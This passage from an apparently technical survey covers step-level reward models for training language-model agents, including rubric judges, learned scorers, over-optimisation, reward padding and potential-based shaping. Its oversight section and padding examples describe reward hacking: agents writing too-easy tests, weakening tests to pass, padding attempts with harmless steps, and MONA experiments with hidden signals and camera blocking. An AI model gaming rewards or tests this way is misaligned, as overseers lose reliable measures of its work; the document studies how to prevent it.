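r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · h(s') − h(s)
```

If h is zero once the task ends, this lowers the Q-value of every step in state s by the same amount, h(s), which leaves their ranking unchanged. InversePRM compares steps only within a state, so this kind of ambiguity does not affect its choices.

Other standards agree on everything the teacher did and disagree elsewhere. Suppose that, in every demonstration, a coding teacher runs the failing test, edits one file, runs the test again and submits. At least four rules fit, but they give different advice once a student has broken an import in a second file and no test will run:

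| Rule that fits the demonstrations | Advice after the mistake |
|---|---|
| See the test fail before fixing the bug, and pass afterwards | Repair the import, then return to the bug |
| Run the test command before and after each edit | Run the command again, although it can't work |
| Edit only one file | Leave the import broken |
| Finish in as few steps as possible | Submit now |

More demonstrations of the same kind would not help choose between the rules that fit them. A demonstration in which the teacher broke an import would help, but a competent teacher may never produce one. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the scores therefore depend on which rule the network happened to learn. In Swamy and colleagues' account, a preference for simple functions helps, but here it does not guarantee that the network learns the right rule, because the simplest rule that fits may be the wrong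 one.

Training the scorer against the student favours rules that separate the teacher from the current student. If the teacher has a bad habit that the student lacks, such as rereading the same file, the scorer rewards the habit. If both already leave the tests unchanged, training does not push the scorer to reward this. *GLARE* (2026), which trains a language model against a discriminator, therefore warns against treating the score as a measure of quality for every policy. Inferred scores can still carry over to some extent. In Fanconi and colleagues' tests, scorers trained with other models, and often on other subjects, improved the choice among one model's solutions in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13 points.

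Developers can investigate what a scorer has learned by changing one feature at a time. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) did this with a discriminator for a robotic ball game, moving the player's peg away from the ball while holding everything else fixed. The score fell steadily with distance. Staying near the ball is sensible play, and the teacher's training reward had included it. But the teacher also moved more slowly than the student, within 0.2 metres per second compared with 1.0, so the discriminator may have told them apart by speed alone.

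## Step scores based on written rules

A scorer inferred from demonstrations doesn't reveal which of the rules that fit them it has learned. Developers can instead write the rules down and have a language model, called a judge, apply them. The written standard is usually a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. If the judge rates how well an attempt τ meets criterion k with a number q_k between 0 and 1, the score is

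```
s(τ) = w_1·q_1(τ) + ... + w_K·q_K(τ),   with weights that add up to 1
```

The judge can apply the rubric to each step or to the finished attempt. Developers usually combine the judge's scores with the outcome reward, because an agent can follow every rule and still fail.

### Two failed attempts

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that crashes on empty input. In attempt A, it reproduces the crash with a short script and edits the right function, but submits without running the tests and misses that the patch breaks another case. In attempt B, it edits an unrelated file, runs the tests, sees them fail and submits anyway. Both attempts earn an outcome reward of 0. A three-criterion rubric separates them:

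| Criterion | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug before editing | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the code that causes the bug | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs the tests after the last edit and acts on failures | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted score | | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, combine a score of this kind with the test result:

```
R = (1 − m)·s         if the tests fail
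R = m + (1 − m)·s     if the tests pass,   with m between 0.5 and 1
```

With m = 0.6, attempt A earns 0.32 and attempt B earns 0.04. A failed attempt earns at most 0.4 and a successful one at least 0.6, so good procedure can't make up for failing the tests.

If GRPO compares just these two attempts, their average reward is 0.18 and their advantages are +0.14 and −0.14. GRPO then divides the advantages by the standard deviation, which is also 0.14, to get +1 and −1. Rubric scores of 0.11 and 0.10 would produce almost the same advantages. When every attempt fails, a small error by the judge can therefore affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

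The rubric doesn't change how GRPO assigns credit within an attempt, so training also reinforces attempt A's decision to submit without running the tests.

### Scores for finished attempts

*SWE-TRACE* describes its scorer as a process reward model, but during training the scorer rates only completed attempts. A model writes a separate rubric for each software issue. The criteria cover which files and functions the agent should change, what kind of edit it should make, whether it works in an orderly way and how many steps it takes. The scorer learns from pairs of attempts, which Han and colleagues rank by test results or by a judge's assessment against the rubric.

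The students trained online with GRPO after SFT. An ablation isolates the rubric score by starting from the same SFT model and changing only the reward. The table shows the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 4B student | 30B student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on test results | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning on test results and rubric scores | 38.9% | 63.5% |

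The rubric added 2.7 points for the smaller student and 2.4 for the larger, or about 13 issues out of 500 in each case. Either gain could be due to chance, but both students scored higher with the rubric and used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. For the smaller student, reinforcement learning on test results alone did slightly worse than SFT, so the full method ended only 1.1 points above SFT.

The rubrics also specify where to fix each bug, so some of the gain may come from these hints. The ablation doesn't separate their effect from that of the criteria about orderly work.

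The scorer helped more when it guided the finished agent. Han and colleagues had the 30-billion-parameter student propose several next steps and used the scorer, which now rated partial attempts, to choose one. This raised the success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts and picking one reached 69.9% but took 64 minutes per issue instead of 37.

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also scores the finished attempt, but concentrates on how the agent checks its own work. One of the rubric's seven criteria rates the fix and carries 15% of the weight. The other six cover matters such as whether the agent's own tests reproduce the issue and whether the agent takes failures seriously. The judge sees the official tests and the correct patch, which help it assess the agent's tests, but it is told not to require the same edit. It is also told to penalise a bad response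 to an error, not the error itself, because errors are common in normal exploration.

Online reinforcement learning with this rubric raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 61.4% to 69.7%. Training on outcome rewards, with a sampling method that balances successes and failures in each group, reached 69.1%. The 0.6-point gap is three issues. The comparison is also between two training recipes rather than the same recipe with and without the rubric, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the process score.

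The judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training. An agent that checks its work better could be useful even if it solves no more issues, but the rise alone doesn't show that this agent checked its work better than one trained on outcomes.

### Credit for individual steps

A rubric can help identify which steps to encourage if the judge applies it during the attempt. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* does this for agents that answer questions with a search engine. In its method, Principle Process Reward, the judge checks whether the agent extracted the right facts from the results, wrote a useful query and was right to search at all. The judge's score for a step is the number of points earned divided by the number available, and the reward is

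```
step reward = judge's score + outcome − 1,   where the outcome is 1 or 0
```

A step that earns four of six points gets a reward of 0.67 if the final answer is correct and −0.33 if it is wrong. Good steps in failed attempts therefore never earn a positive reward, but they lose less than bad ones.

In one attempt, the agent had to say whether King Diamond or Bob Marley came from Europe. It typed the literal word "query" into the search engine, received a page about Quakers, and answered correctly from memory. The judge gave the search one point out of six, for a reward of 0.17. An outcome reward would have treated this search as a full success. But the judge accepted the agent's statement that King Diamond was born in Germany, although he is Danish.

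The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on about 2,000 search attempts that two larger models had scored. On a benchmark split almost evenly between good and bad intermediate steps, it was right 61.3% of the time, up from 59.0% before fine-tuning. A 235-billion-parameter model without this fine-tuning was right only 11.6% of the time, partly because it often answered the question instead of grading the step.

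The students trained online, with a limit of two or three turns per question. Across seven question sets, a 3-billion-parameter student gave the exact answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, a similar agent trained on outcomes. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 40.0% and 37.6%. The researchers compared the students with separate systems that they retrained, and no ablation isolates the effect of the process score.

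The ablations show that it matters how the rewards are combined. On three of the question sets, the smaller student scored 49.1% with the formula above and 38.4% when it received the raw step scores and the outcome reward without normalisation. Search-R1 averaged 42.9% on the same sets, so a poorly combined process score may be worse than none.

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that step scores can help. Its agent researches open-ended questions and writes reports. Each question has its own rubric, which the judge uses to score both the report and the evidence that each tool call returns.

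The judge records the evidence already found for each criterion. When the agent opens a page, the step earns 0.5 for each criterion on which the page adds valuable new evidence, 0.2 for partial new support and nothing for repetition. A page that adds valuable new evidence on one criterion and partial new support on another earns 0.7. The search that found the page shares this credit, and also earns 0.1 for each criterion supported by a snippet from a result the agent didn't open. No step can score more than 1.

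The program then compares each step's credit with the average for all steps in eight attempts at the question. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The page worth 0.7 gets a process advantage of +1.6, and a useless page gets −1.2. If the report was somewhat worse than average, with an outcome advantage of −0.5, the totals are +1.1 for the useful page and −1.7 for the useless one. Training therefore encourages the useful step even though the attempt was below average.

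The student had 8 billion parameters and trained online after SFT on 1,505 research attempts. The GRPO baseline had the same starting model, questions, outcome reward and training budget, so this ablation isolates the effect of the process score. The average score over four benchmarks was 52.4 after SFT, 58.2 after GRPO and 61.7 after online training with the process score. Both online students trained on states they had reached themselves, and the extra 3.5 points came from changing the training signal.

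Process credit also made the research more efficient. With at most eight tool turns, the student's reports scored 67.7 on held-out questions like those in training, while the GRPO student never exceeded 66.4, whatever the limit on turns. Judging the steps added work, but training took 15% less time overall, partly because the attempts became shorter. Removing the record of earlier evidence lowered the average score over three benchmarks by 3.0 points.

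### Rubrics derived from trajectories

A model can make a latent standard explicit by comparing good and bad attempts and writing down what separates them. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this while the student trains online to answer questions with a search engine. From each group of attempts, the program selects those with the best, second-best and worst answers. A language model compares them and drafts rules about the search process.

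ARBOR keeps a draft rule only if it distinguishes between the attempts and its scores correlate with the quality of their answers. The model later merges similar drafts into rules that apply across questions, and the program retires rules that stop being informative. One of the most used rules is about stopping once there is enough evidence. Two rules are active at a time. For each rule, the judge compares pairs of complete attempts and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, so ARBOR doesn't score individual steps either. The program measures the resulting score relative to the group's average and adds a tenth of it to the outcome reward.

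This table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions:

| Reward | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 55.6% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| Outcome and fixed rubrics for each question | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.7% |
| Outcome and derived rules, discarded after one use | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| Outcome and derived rules, kept and merged (ARBOR) | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

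The comparison with GRPO isolates the effect of the rubric reward and shows gains of 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points. Part of the benefit probably came from groups in which every attempt earned the same outcome reward. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the rules reduced the share of groups with no training signal from 40.7% to 23.4%. The model that served as judge in training also graded these answers, which could favour ARBOR. Liu and colleagues found the same trend with an independent grader, but the gains in exact matches were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points.

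A developer can read ARBOR's rules and remove a bad one, which isn't possible with the scorer InversePRM learns. But ARBOR discards any rule that doesn't correlate with the outcome reward, so the remaining rules can repeat that reward's faults. Scores estimated from later success can have the same problem.

*ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) derives rubrics for data-science agents and uses them to give an agent written feedback while it works, without training it. A model extracted 906 good and bad behaviours from earlier attempts at 38 machine-learning competitions. The researchers clustered the behaviours most likely to explain the differences in results and added two criteria about repeated attempts, which gave them 19 rubrics. The judge can add, change or retire rubrics for each new task.

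A judge cannot always apply such rules just by reading the agent's account of its work. In one task, the agent had to classify voice clips, but a wrong file path made every clip load as silence. The agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown", and nothing in the trajectory indicated an error. The judge found the fault by running its own code on the agent's files.

With this supervision, the agent placed an average of 8.2 percentile points higher on the competition leaderboards than with the same setup and no judge. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, because the judge was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could also diagnose problems and suggest fixes. The rubrics came from attempts at the same 38 competitions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

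### Judging procedure for the sake of oversight

There are reasons to judge procedure besides better performance. Outcome rewards reinforce anything that produces the measured result, including methods the developer never intended, and the developer may not be able to tell from the result that anything went wrong. In its 2022 proposal to supervise process, Ought argued that this gets more dangerous as systems become better at gaming the measure. Ought also pointed out that the outcomes of some work, such as long-range forecasting, arrive too late to train on. An overseer who understands each step can judge it without waiting for the outcome.

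This argument assumes that the overseer can recognise a good step. Steps that look harmless one at a time may add up to a harmful plan, and an overseer may reject a good step that looks strange. Adding process scores to an outcome reward provides only partial protection, because the outcome reward still reinforces steps that set up successful cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) designed MONA, short for *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, to remove that benefit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

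```
ordinary credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + ... + r_T
MONA credit for step t     = r_t + approval of step t
```

The overseer may approve a step because it seems likely to be useful later. But later outcomes never change the step's credit, so training can't teach the agent to prepare a trick that the overseer hasn't foreseen and approved.

For example, suppose a model writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Thorough tests give the code a 50% chance of passing, and easy ones give it a 95% chance. The overseer gives the thorough tests an approval of 0.8 and the easy ones 0.6. If training adds the later result to the approval, the easy tests score higher on average, at 1.55 to 1.3. Under MONA, only the approval counts, so the thorough tests score higher, at 0.8 to 0.6.

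Farquhar and colleagues tested a task of this form. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, and its measured reward rose while the real quality of its code fell. MONA prevented this. Their other experiments involved hidden signals in loan decisions and a simulated agent that could block a camera. All three experiments were small, and the two with language models had only two steps.

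The drawback is that the agent can't discover useful preparatory steps that the overseer doesn't anticipate. In the earlier debugger example, an agent trained with MONA wouldn't learn to open the debugger unless the overseer already understood why that would help.

Two ablations of Dr.Credit give a rough idea of how much this might lower performance. In one, Zhu and colleagues removed the outcome advantage from the research steps, so these steps received only process credit, while the final report still earned its outcome reward. The average over three benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 63.2, still above GRPO's 62.0. In the other, they passed each step's credit back to all earlier steps at a discount, and the average over four benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 59.9.

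Neither version fully implements MONA, because searches still earned credit for pages the agent opened later. Research may also be an unusually easy case, since the judge can assess a page's value as soon as the agent opens it. The loss in performance would probably be larger on tasks where the benefits of early steps appear much later. These ablations measure only performance, not whether the agent became less likely to cheat.

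### Teaching a standard through SFT

Developers can also use a judge to choose which steps a student copies. Peng and colleagues did this with 32,536 failed attempts by teacher models. They gave each teacher its full attempt and the test result, and asked it to estimate the chance of success at key steps. They interpolated the estimates for the other steps and selected the stretches where the chance rose by at least five percentage points per step. They then used SFT to train the student only on the actions in those stretches, with the earlier history as context.

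These judgements estimate progress instead of applying a written rubric, but they let developers train on failures they usually discard. In 98.9% of the attempts, the estimated chance of success rose during exploration and fell before submission. The selected steps therefore mainly teach the student to navigate the code, and are less likely to show how to recover from a bad edit.

SFT can also teach the standard itself and the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories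 about AI systems behaving well. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The contrast is like that between copying a teacher's steps and learning the rule behind them. The student models never practised in the test situations, so fixed text can sometimes change behaviour in states that the training data don't cover. But these experiments tested how a model behaves, not how well it performs long tasks. An agent could learn from a document that it should repair a broken import first and still not know how to repair it.

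## How step scorers behave in unfamiliar states

A step scorer is a trained model, and its scores are most reliable in states like those it learned from. As training changes the student, the student visits new states and tries new steps, which the scorer must score with little or no relevant data. Just as a cloned policy makes worse choices when it drifts into unfamiliar states, the scorer gives wrong scores there, and the student then learns from them.

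### Over-optimising a fixed scorer

In Choudhury's AgentPRM experiment, the scorer learned to predict later success from 10,000 finished attempts at household tasks, then stayed fixed while the student trained against it. The student's success rate climbed to 82%, but after 400 training steps it began to fall, eventually reaching 70%. The average process score on validation data kept rising the whole time, so a developer who watched only the score would have missed the decline.

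A small example shows how the score and the success rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in some state the student nearly always takes an ordinary step, which leads to success 60% of the time and scores 0.6. In 1% of cases it takes an odd step, which leads to success only 20% of the time. The scorer has seen very few odd steps and wrongly gives them 0.9. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the ideal update multiplies each step's probability by exp(score/0.1) and rescales, so the odd step gains a factor of about 20 on the ordinary one. Two such updates with the same scorer have these effects:

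| | Share of odd steps | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.60 | 60% |
| After one update | 17% | 0.65 | 53% |
| After two updates | 80% | 0.84 | 28% |

Choudhury names two causes of over-optimisation. The student may move too far from the policy whose attempts trained the scorer, or the scorer may have learned from too few attempts to generalise. AgentPRM's KL penalty limits this distance by keeping each round's student close to the previous one, which produced the scorer's data. In the example, this kind of penalty slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. To study the effect of the amount of data, Choudhury trained scorers on 10,000 and 70,000 attempts. The published curve is for 10,000 attempts, so it doesn't show how much the extra attempts help.

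Measuring the success rate reveals the problem but requires many complete attempts. Choudhury looked for a warning that takes less work by training several scorers on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising. One likely reason is that the attempts all came from the same student, so every scorer lacked data on the same states.

New attempts would help more. In the example, 1,000 visits to the state include about 10 odd steps before training and about 170 after one update. A scorer retrained on the later visits would have plenty of evidence that the odd step usually fails. Choudhury found that retraining this way let the student improve again after each plateau.

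### Whether scorers generalise further than policies

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentRM* that scorers perform better in unfamiliar states than cloned policies do. Fine-tuning a policy trains it to produce particular sequences of words and makes valid alternatives less likely. A scorer only has to learn how promising a state is, which should depend less on how an action is worded. If they are right, a fixed scorer would stay useful for longer.

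To test this, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one task at a time, either as a policy or as a scorer, and measured the effect on three tasks. The tasks were WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. The scorer's job was to choose the best of five complete attempts by the policy model. The table shows the change in performance, in points:

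| Fine-tuned on | Model fine-tuned | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Policy | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| WebShop | Scorer | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | Policy | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
| ALFWorld | Scorer | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| SciWorld | Policy | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
| SciWorld | Scorer | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

On tasks not used in training, fine-tuning the policy lowered performance by 33 points on average, while fine-tuning the scorer raised it by 4. The scorer clearly helped in three of the six cases and made little difference in the others. On the training tasks, fine-tuning the policy raised performance about twice as much as fine-tuning the scorer.

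This comparison favours the scorer because a fine-tuned scorer can do less damage than a fine-tuned policy. Fine-tuning a scorer leaves the policy's skills intact, and even random scores would only produce a random choice among the policy's attempts. A fine-tuned policy can lose the ability to do a task. Xia and colleagues noticed, for example, that a policy trained on SciWorld overfitted to that game's set of actions. The experiment shows that fine-tuning a scorer is safer than fine-tuning a policy, but it is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate in unfamiliar states.

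The full AgentRM scorer was trained on all three tasks. An agent trained by SFT explored each task as a branching tree of attempts, and the scorer was trained to predict the average final reward from each state in the tree. Using the scorer to pick one of five attempts by a policy without fine-tuning raised the average score over nine tasks from 52.7 to 61.5. Scores rose on five of the six tasks that were new to the scorer, including a rise from 52.1 to 70.6 on the grid world BabyAI, but fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on the sixth, a set of planning games. Scorers also did better than fine-tuned policies trained on about the same number of examples, so the amount of data does not explain the advantage.

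Xia and colleagues also changed the wording of the available actions in ALFWorld. One fine-tuned agent, AgentGym, succeeded on 61.9% of tasks with the original wording and on as few as 5.9% with new wording. With AgentRM, the success rate stayed between 48.5% and 54.5%. Much of this stability probably comes from the policy, which had not been trained on the original wording.

Changing the policy is a closer test of drift, because a different policy produces different states. AgentRM was trained only on states from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter version from 62.4 to 74.9. It also raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 52.1 to 59.3, but that model's score on one tool-use task fell from 80.0 to 48.3. Choosing randomly among the model's attempts would probably not have lowered the score so much, so the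 scorer seems to have systematically given bad attempts higher scores. An average gain can hide such a failure, and a student trained against the scorer on that task would learn from the scorer's errors.

Choosing from more candidates also makes a scorer's errors more likely to affect the choice. Xia and colleagues increased the number of attempts on the planning games from 8 to 128. The scorer that predicts final rewards kept improving the results, but one that derives its scores from log-ratios eventually made them worse. The researchers did not train a policy against either scorer.

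### Benchmarks for scorers of agent steps

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), one of several benchmarks that compare step scores directly with labels, contains 984 decisions by tool-using agents. Each case includes the history, a correct action and a plausible wrong one, so choosing at random would be right half the time. Three scorers trained on mathematics were right 50.8% to 52.8% of the time, and one trained on web navigation was right 49.2% of the time. Similarly, the best mathematics-trained scorer in Oh and colleagues' study was barely better than chance at choosing among agents' attempts.

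Li and colleagues then trained three scorers for tool use, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model. The training cases came from two of the benchmark's four sources, which makes it possible to compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Averaging the two sources in each group gives these accuracies:

| Scorer | Sources used in training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.0% | 64.9% |
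| SFT on the correct choice | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| SFT on reasoning and the correct choice | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the correct choice | 78.2% | 79.0% |

Both SFT scorers became less accurate than the starting model on unfamiliar sources, so a scorer can overfit much as a cloned policy does. The reinforcement-learning scorer improved on both familiar and unfamiliar sources. How well a scorer generalises therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers train it, and judging actions instead of producing them does not guarantee good generalisation.

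Results on one of the familiar sources are hard to interpret. GPT-5 helped check the benchmark's labels, but it chose the labelled action in only 44.1% of that source's cases, which is worse than chance. Some of the trained scorers' improvement on that source may come from learning patterns specific to the dataset.

A scorer's accuracy on the benchmark predicts to some extent how much it helps an agent. When Li and colleagues used different models to choose among eight options, the models with higher benchmark accuracy improved the agent more. Those with accuracies below 50% often made the agent worse than it was without a scorer.

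*AgentProcessBench* tests whether general language models can judge whole trajectories. It contains 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts. Two annotators independently labelled the steps in each attempt as helpful, neutral or harmful, and they agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Later steps that depended on a mistake also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it.

The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first harmful step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of attempts. The first harmful step matters especially for drift because it is often where the agent leaves the states that demonstrations cover.

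The models also tended to label steps as helpful too often, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps. Labelling every step helpful would be right about 63% of the time, by a rough calculation from the published proportions, and eight of the 11 open models did worse.

Imperfect step labels can still help a model choose among finished attempts. On a set of research questions, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 chose a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only the final result, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the gain is probably four questions.

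Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, looked at why existing scorers fail on data analysis. They had an agent answer each question up to 16 times. Using ThinkPRM, one of these scorers, to choose an answer raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0%, but simply taking the most common answer did at least as well. Two kinds of error stood out:

- **Missed silent errors.** In one attempt, the agent's code was supposed to draw a risk zone on a map. The code ran and saved an image, but the zone was missing. The scorer marked the step correct.
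- **Penalties for exploration.** In another attempt, the agent guessed a column name before it had seen the table, and received an error message that would have helped it find the right name. The scorer treated this as a failure.

Mathematical solutions don't include files to inspect or failed commands that do no harm, so a scorer trained on them has little preparation for judging either. Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter scorer that can run its own code in the agent's workspace and gives neutral scores to errors the agent can correct. They trained it on more than 7,000 labelled examples from data analysis. Its choices improved agents by 7.21% on one benchmark and 11.28% on another, and reinforcement learning with its scores did better than training on outcomes alone. A scorer can therefore handle such states, but this one needed the ability to run code and training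 data from the same field.

Similar benchmarks are appearing for other agents. *CUARewardBench* (2025), for instance, labels the steps of agents that operate computers from screenshots.

### How adding up scores can reward padding

Even if each score is reasonable, adding the scores over an attempt can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a scorer rates the soundness of each step from 0 to 1. A good attempt has six steps that score 0.9 each. A flawed attempt has five such steps and one serious mistake that scores 0.2. A third attempt makes the same mistake but gets the highest total because it then rereads files ten times, and each harmless reread scores 0.85.

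| Attempt | Sum | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.4 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| Flawed and padded | 13.2 | 0.83 | 0.2 |

Training on the sum of the step scores would teach the student to reread files, even if a successful attempt also earned an outcome reward of 1. Averaging the scores weakens this incentive, but padding still slightly raises the flawed attempt's score. Repeated steps can also be familiar ones that the scorer rates confidently, while a difficult repair takes the student into an unfamiliar state.

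Scores may also rise simply because an attempt continues. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes CER, a scorer that predicts from part of a coding attempt whether the attempt will succeed, and tests it on one attempt at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final results of the attempts were the same throughout. Log loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.755 to 3.514. Always predicting a 50% chance would give a log loss of 0.693.

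CER is meant to compare different attempts at the same step number, where a rise shared by all attempts does no harm. It would be misleading as a step reward, because a student rewarded for increases in the score would receive an average of about 0.42 between steps 10 and 100 just by continuing.

**Potential-based shaping**, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell set out in 1999, makes such gains cancel. It adds γ · h(s') − h(s) to the reward for each step from s to s', the same change that leaves the ranking of steps intact in InversePRM. Here h(s) is the state's potential, which is zero once the task has ended. Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of success and γ = 1. If opening the right file raises the potential from 0.3 to 0.5, that step receives +0.2. If closing the file lowers it back to 0.3, that step receives −0.2. Opening and closing the file ten times therefore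 adds nothing in total, whereas a scorer that rewarded only the increases would give 2 points. If γ is 0.95, each step that leaves the potential at 0.5 receives −0.025.

Over a complete attempt, the extra rewards add up to −h at the starting state, whatever happens in between. Every attempt at the same task gets the same total extra reward, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. This holds even if the agent never returns to the same state, so it also works when the state includes the full history.

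Shaping also offers some protection when the scorer is wrong in an unfamiliar state. A step into an overrated state earns a high reward, but lower rewards later in the attempt cancel the gain. Training loses this protection if it credits each step only with its own immediate reward. Even when training also counts later rewards, a bad potential can slow learning by sending the student in unhelpful directions.

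The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged also limits scorers that judge procedure. If an agent can pass by weakening a test, and the outcome reward accepts this, shaping can't make an honest repair the better policy. A developer who wants to change which behaviour is best has to add a reward that does not cancel out.

**PURE**, a method for reasoning models, uses the lowest score instead of the sum. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues described it in *Stop Summation* (2025). The credit for a step is

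```
credit for step t = lowest score among steps t, t+1, ..., T
```

For step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, adding up the present and future scores gives credits of 2.7, 1.8, 1.6 and 0.8, so the mistake in the second step gets more credit than the good steps after it. Taking the lowest of the present and future scores instead gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Extra steps then can't raise the credit of earlier ones, which removes the incentive to pad. Good steps after a mistake also keep their credit, which matters for learning to recover.

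However, the lowest score is sensitive to scorer errors. If the scorer wrongly gives a low score to 2% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, about 64% of flawless 50-step attempts contain at least one such error. Every step before that point then loses credit. Qiu and colleagues found scorers that mistake exploration for failure, and such scorers would often make this error in agent tasks. Unfamiliar states would probably make it more common.

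### Retraining the scorer with the student

Choudhury's scorer becomes outdated as the student changes during each round, and is updated in the next. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025 for single-turn tasks, instead updates the scorer after every batch of the student's attempts, without step labels. The scorer is a language model that learns from whether the student's new answers passed or failed. The reward for each token is a log-ratio of the scorer's probability for that token to a reference model's.

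iStar adapts this idea to agents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, argue that rewards for single tokens are too fine-grained for long attempts, so iStar scores whole steps:

```
step score = β · log( scorer's probability of the step
                    ÷ student's probability of the step before the update )
```

Each training cycle has four stages:

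1. The student attempts each task eight times, and a checker or judge rates the results.
2. The scorer trains on pairs of better and worse attempts, using a version of DPO.
3. The latest scorer rates every step. The program standardises these scores across all the steps in the eight attempts.
4. The program adds each step's standardised score to the standardised outcome reward for its attempt, and the student trains on the total.

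If the scorer gives a step a probability of 0.3 and the student gave it 0.2, the score is about 0.02 with β = 0.05. If the group's average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the step gets an advantage of about +1. As in Dr.Credit, this advantage can outweigh a below-average result for the whole attempt.

Liu and colleagues argue that training the agent and the step scorer on the same fresh attempts keeps their data consistent and limits covariate shift. iStar has no KL penalty, because a successful agent may need to behave very differently from the starting model. It relies on updating the scorer as the agent changes, while AgentPRM relies partly on limiting how far the agent moves from its starting model.

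iStar was first released as OPRL. In that version, *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a theorem that the scores are a form of potential-based shaping and so preserve the best policy. The theorem concerns the total of the scores over an attempt, but training credits each step with its own score, so the guarantee does not cover the method as used. The theory section of the 2026 version omits the theorem.

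The main tests used students with 7 billion parameters. One shopped on WebShop and the other played VisualSokoban, a version of Sokoban shown as images. The outcome-only baseline, RLOO, compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group:

| Training | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Outcome rewards only (RLOO) | 77.4% | 86.3% |
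| PRIME | 81.5% | – |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

These are averages over three runs. RLOO used the same settings with and without iStar, and in both cases the student trained in states it had reached itself, so the difference comes from the step scores. On WebShop, iStar reached the outcome-only student's score in about half as many training steps. GRPO, the best outcome-only method on WebShop, succeeded 80.1% of the time, so iStar's lead over it was smaller, but more than six points.

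Ablations with one run each suggest that the way step scores enter training matters. On WebShop, success was 76.6% with outcome rewards alone and 89.1% with iStar. Scoring single tokens gave 82.0%, and adding the step scores to the outcome reward before calculating advantages gave 81.3%.

iStar also works when no program can check the result. On SOTOPIA, a simulation of social conversations, a language-model judge rates how well the agent achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. On hard scenarios, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 7.92 with GRPO and 8.06 with iStar when it talked to itself. With GPT-4o as its partner, the scores were 6.68 and 7.16. The paper calls these gains of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

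The evidence that retraining prevents over-optimisation is less direct. In longer runs, iStar's validation results stayed stable, while those of outcome-only RLOO became unstable and could decline. However, the main results use each run's best validation score, which would hide any later decline. The main ablations also don't include a frozen scorer, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from retraining rather than from having step scores at all. Retraining also can't correct faults in the outcome reward or judge that ranks the attempts.

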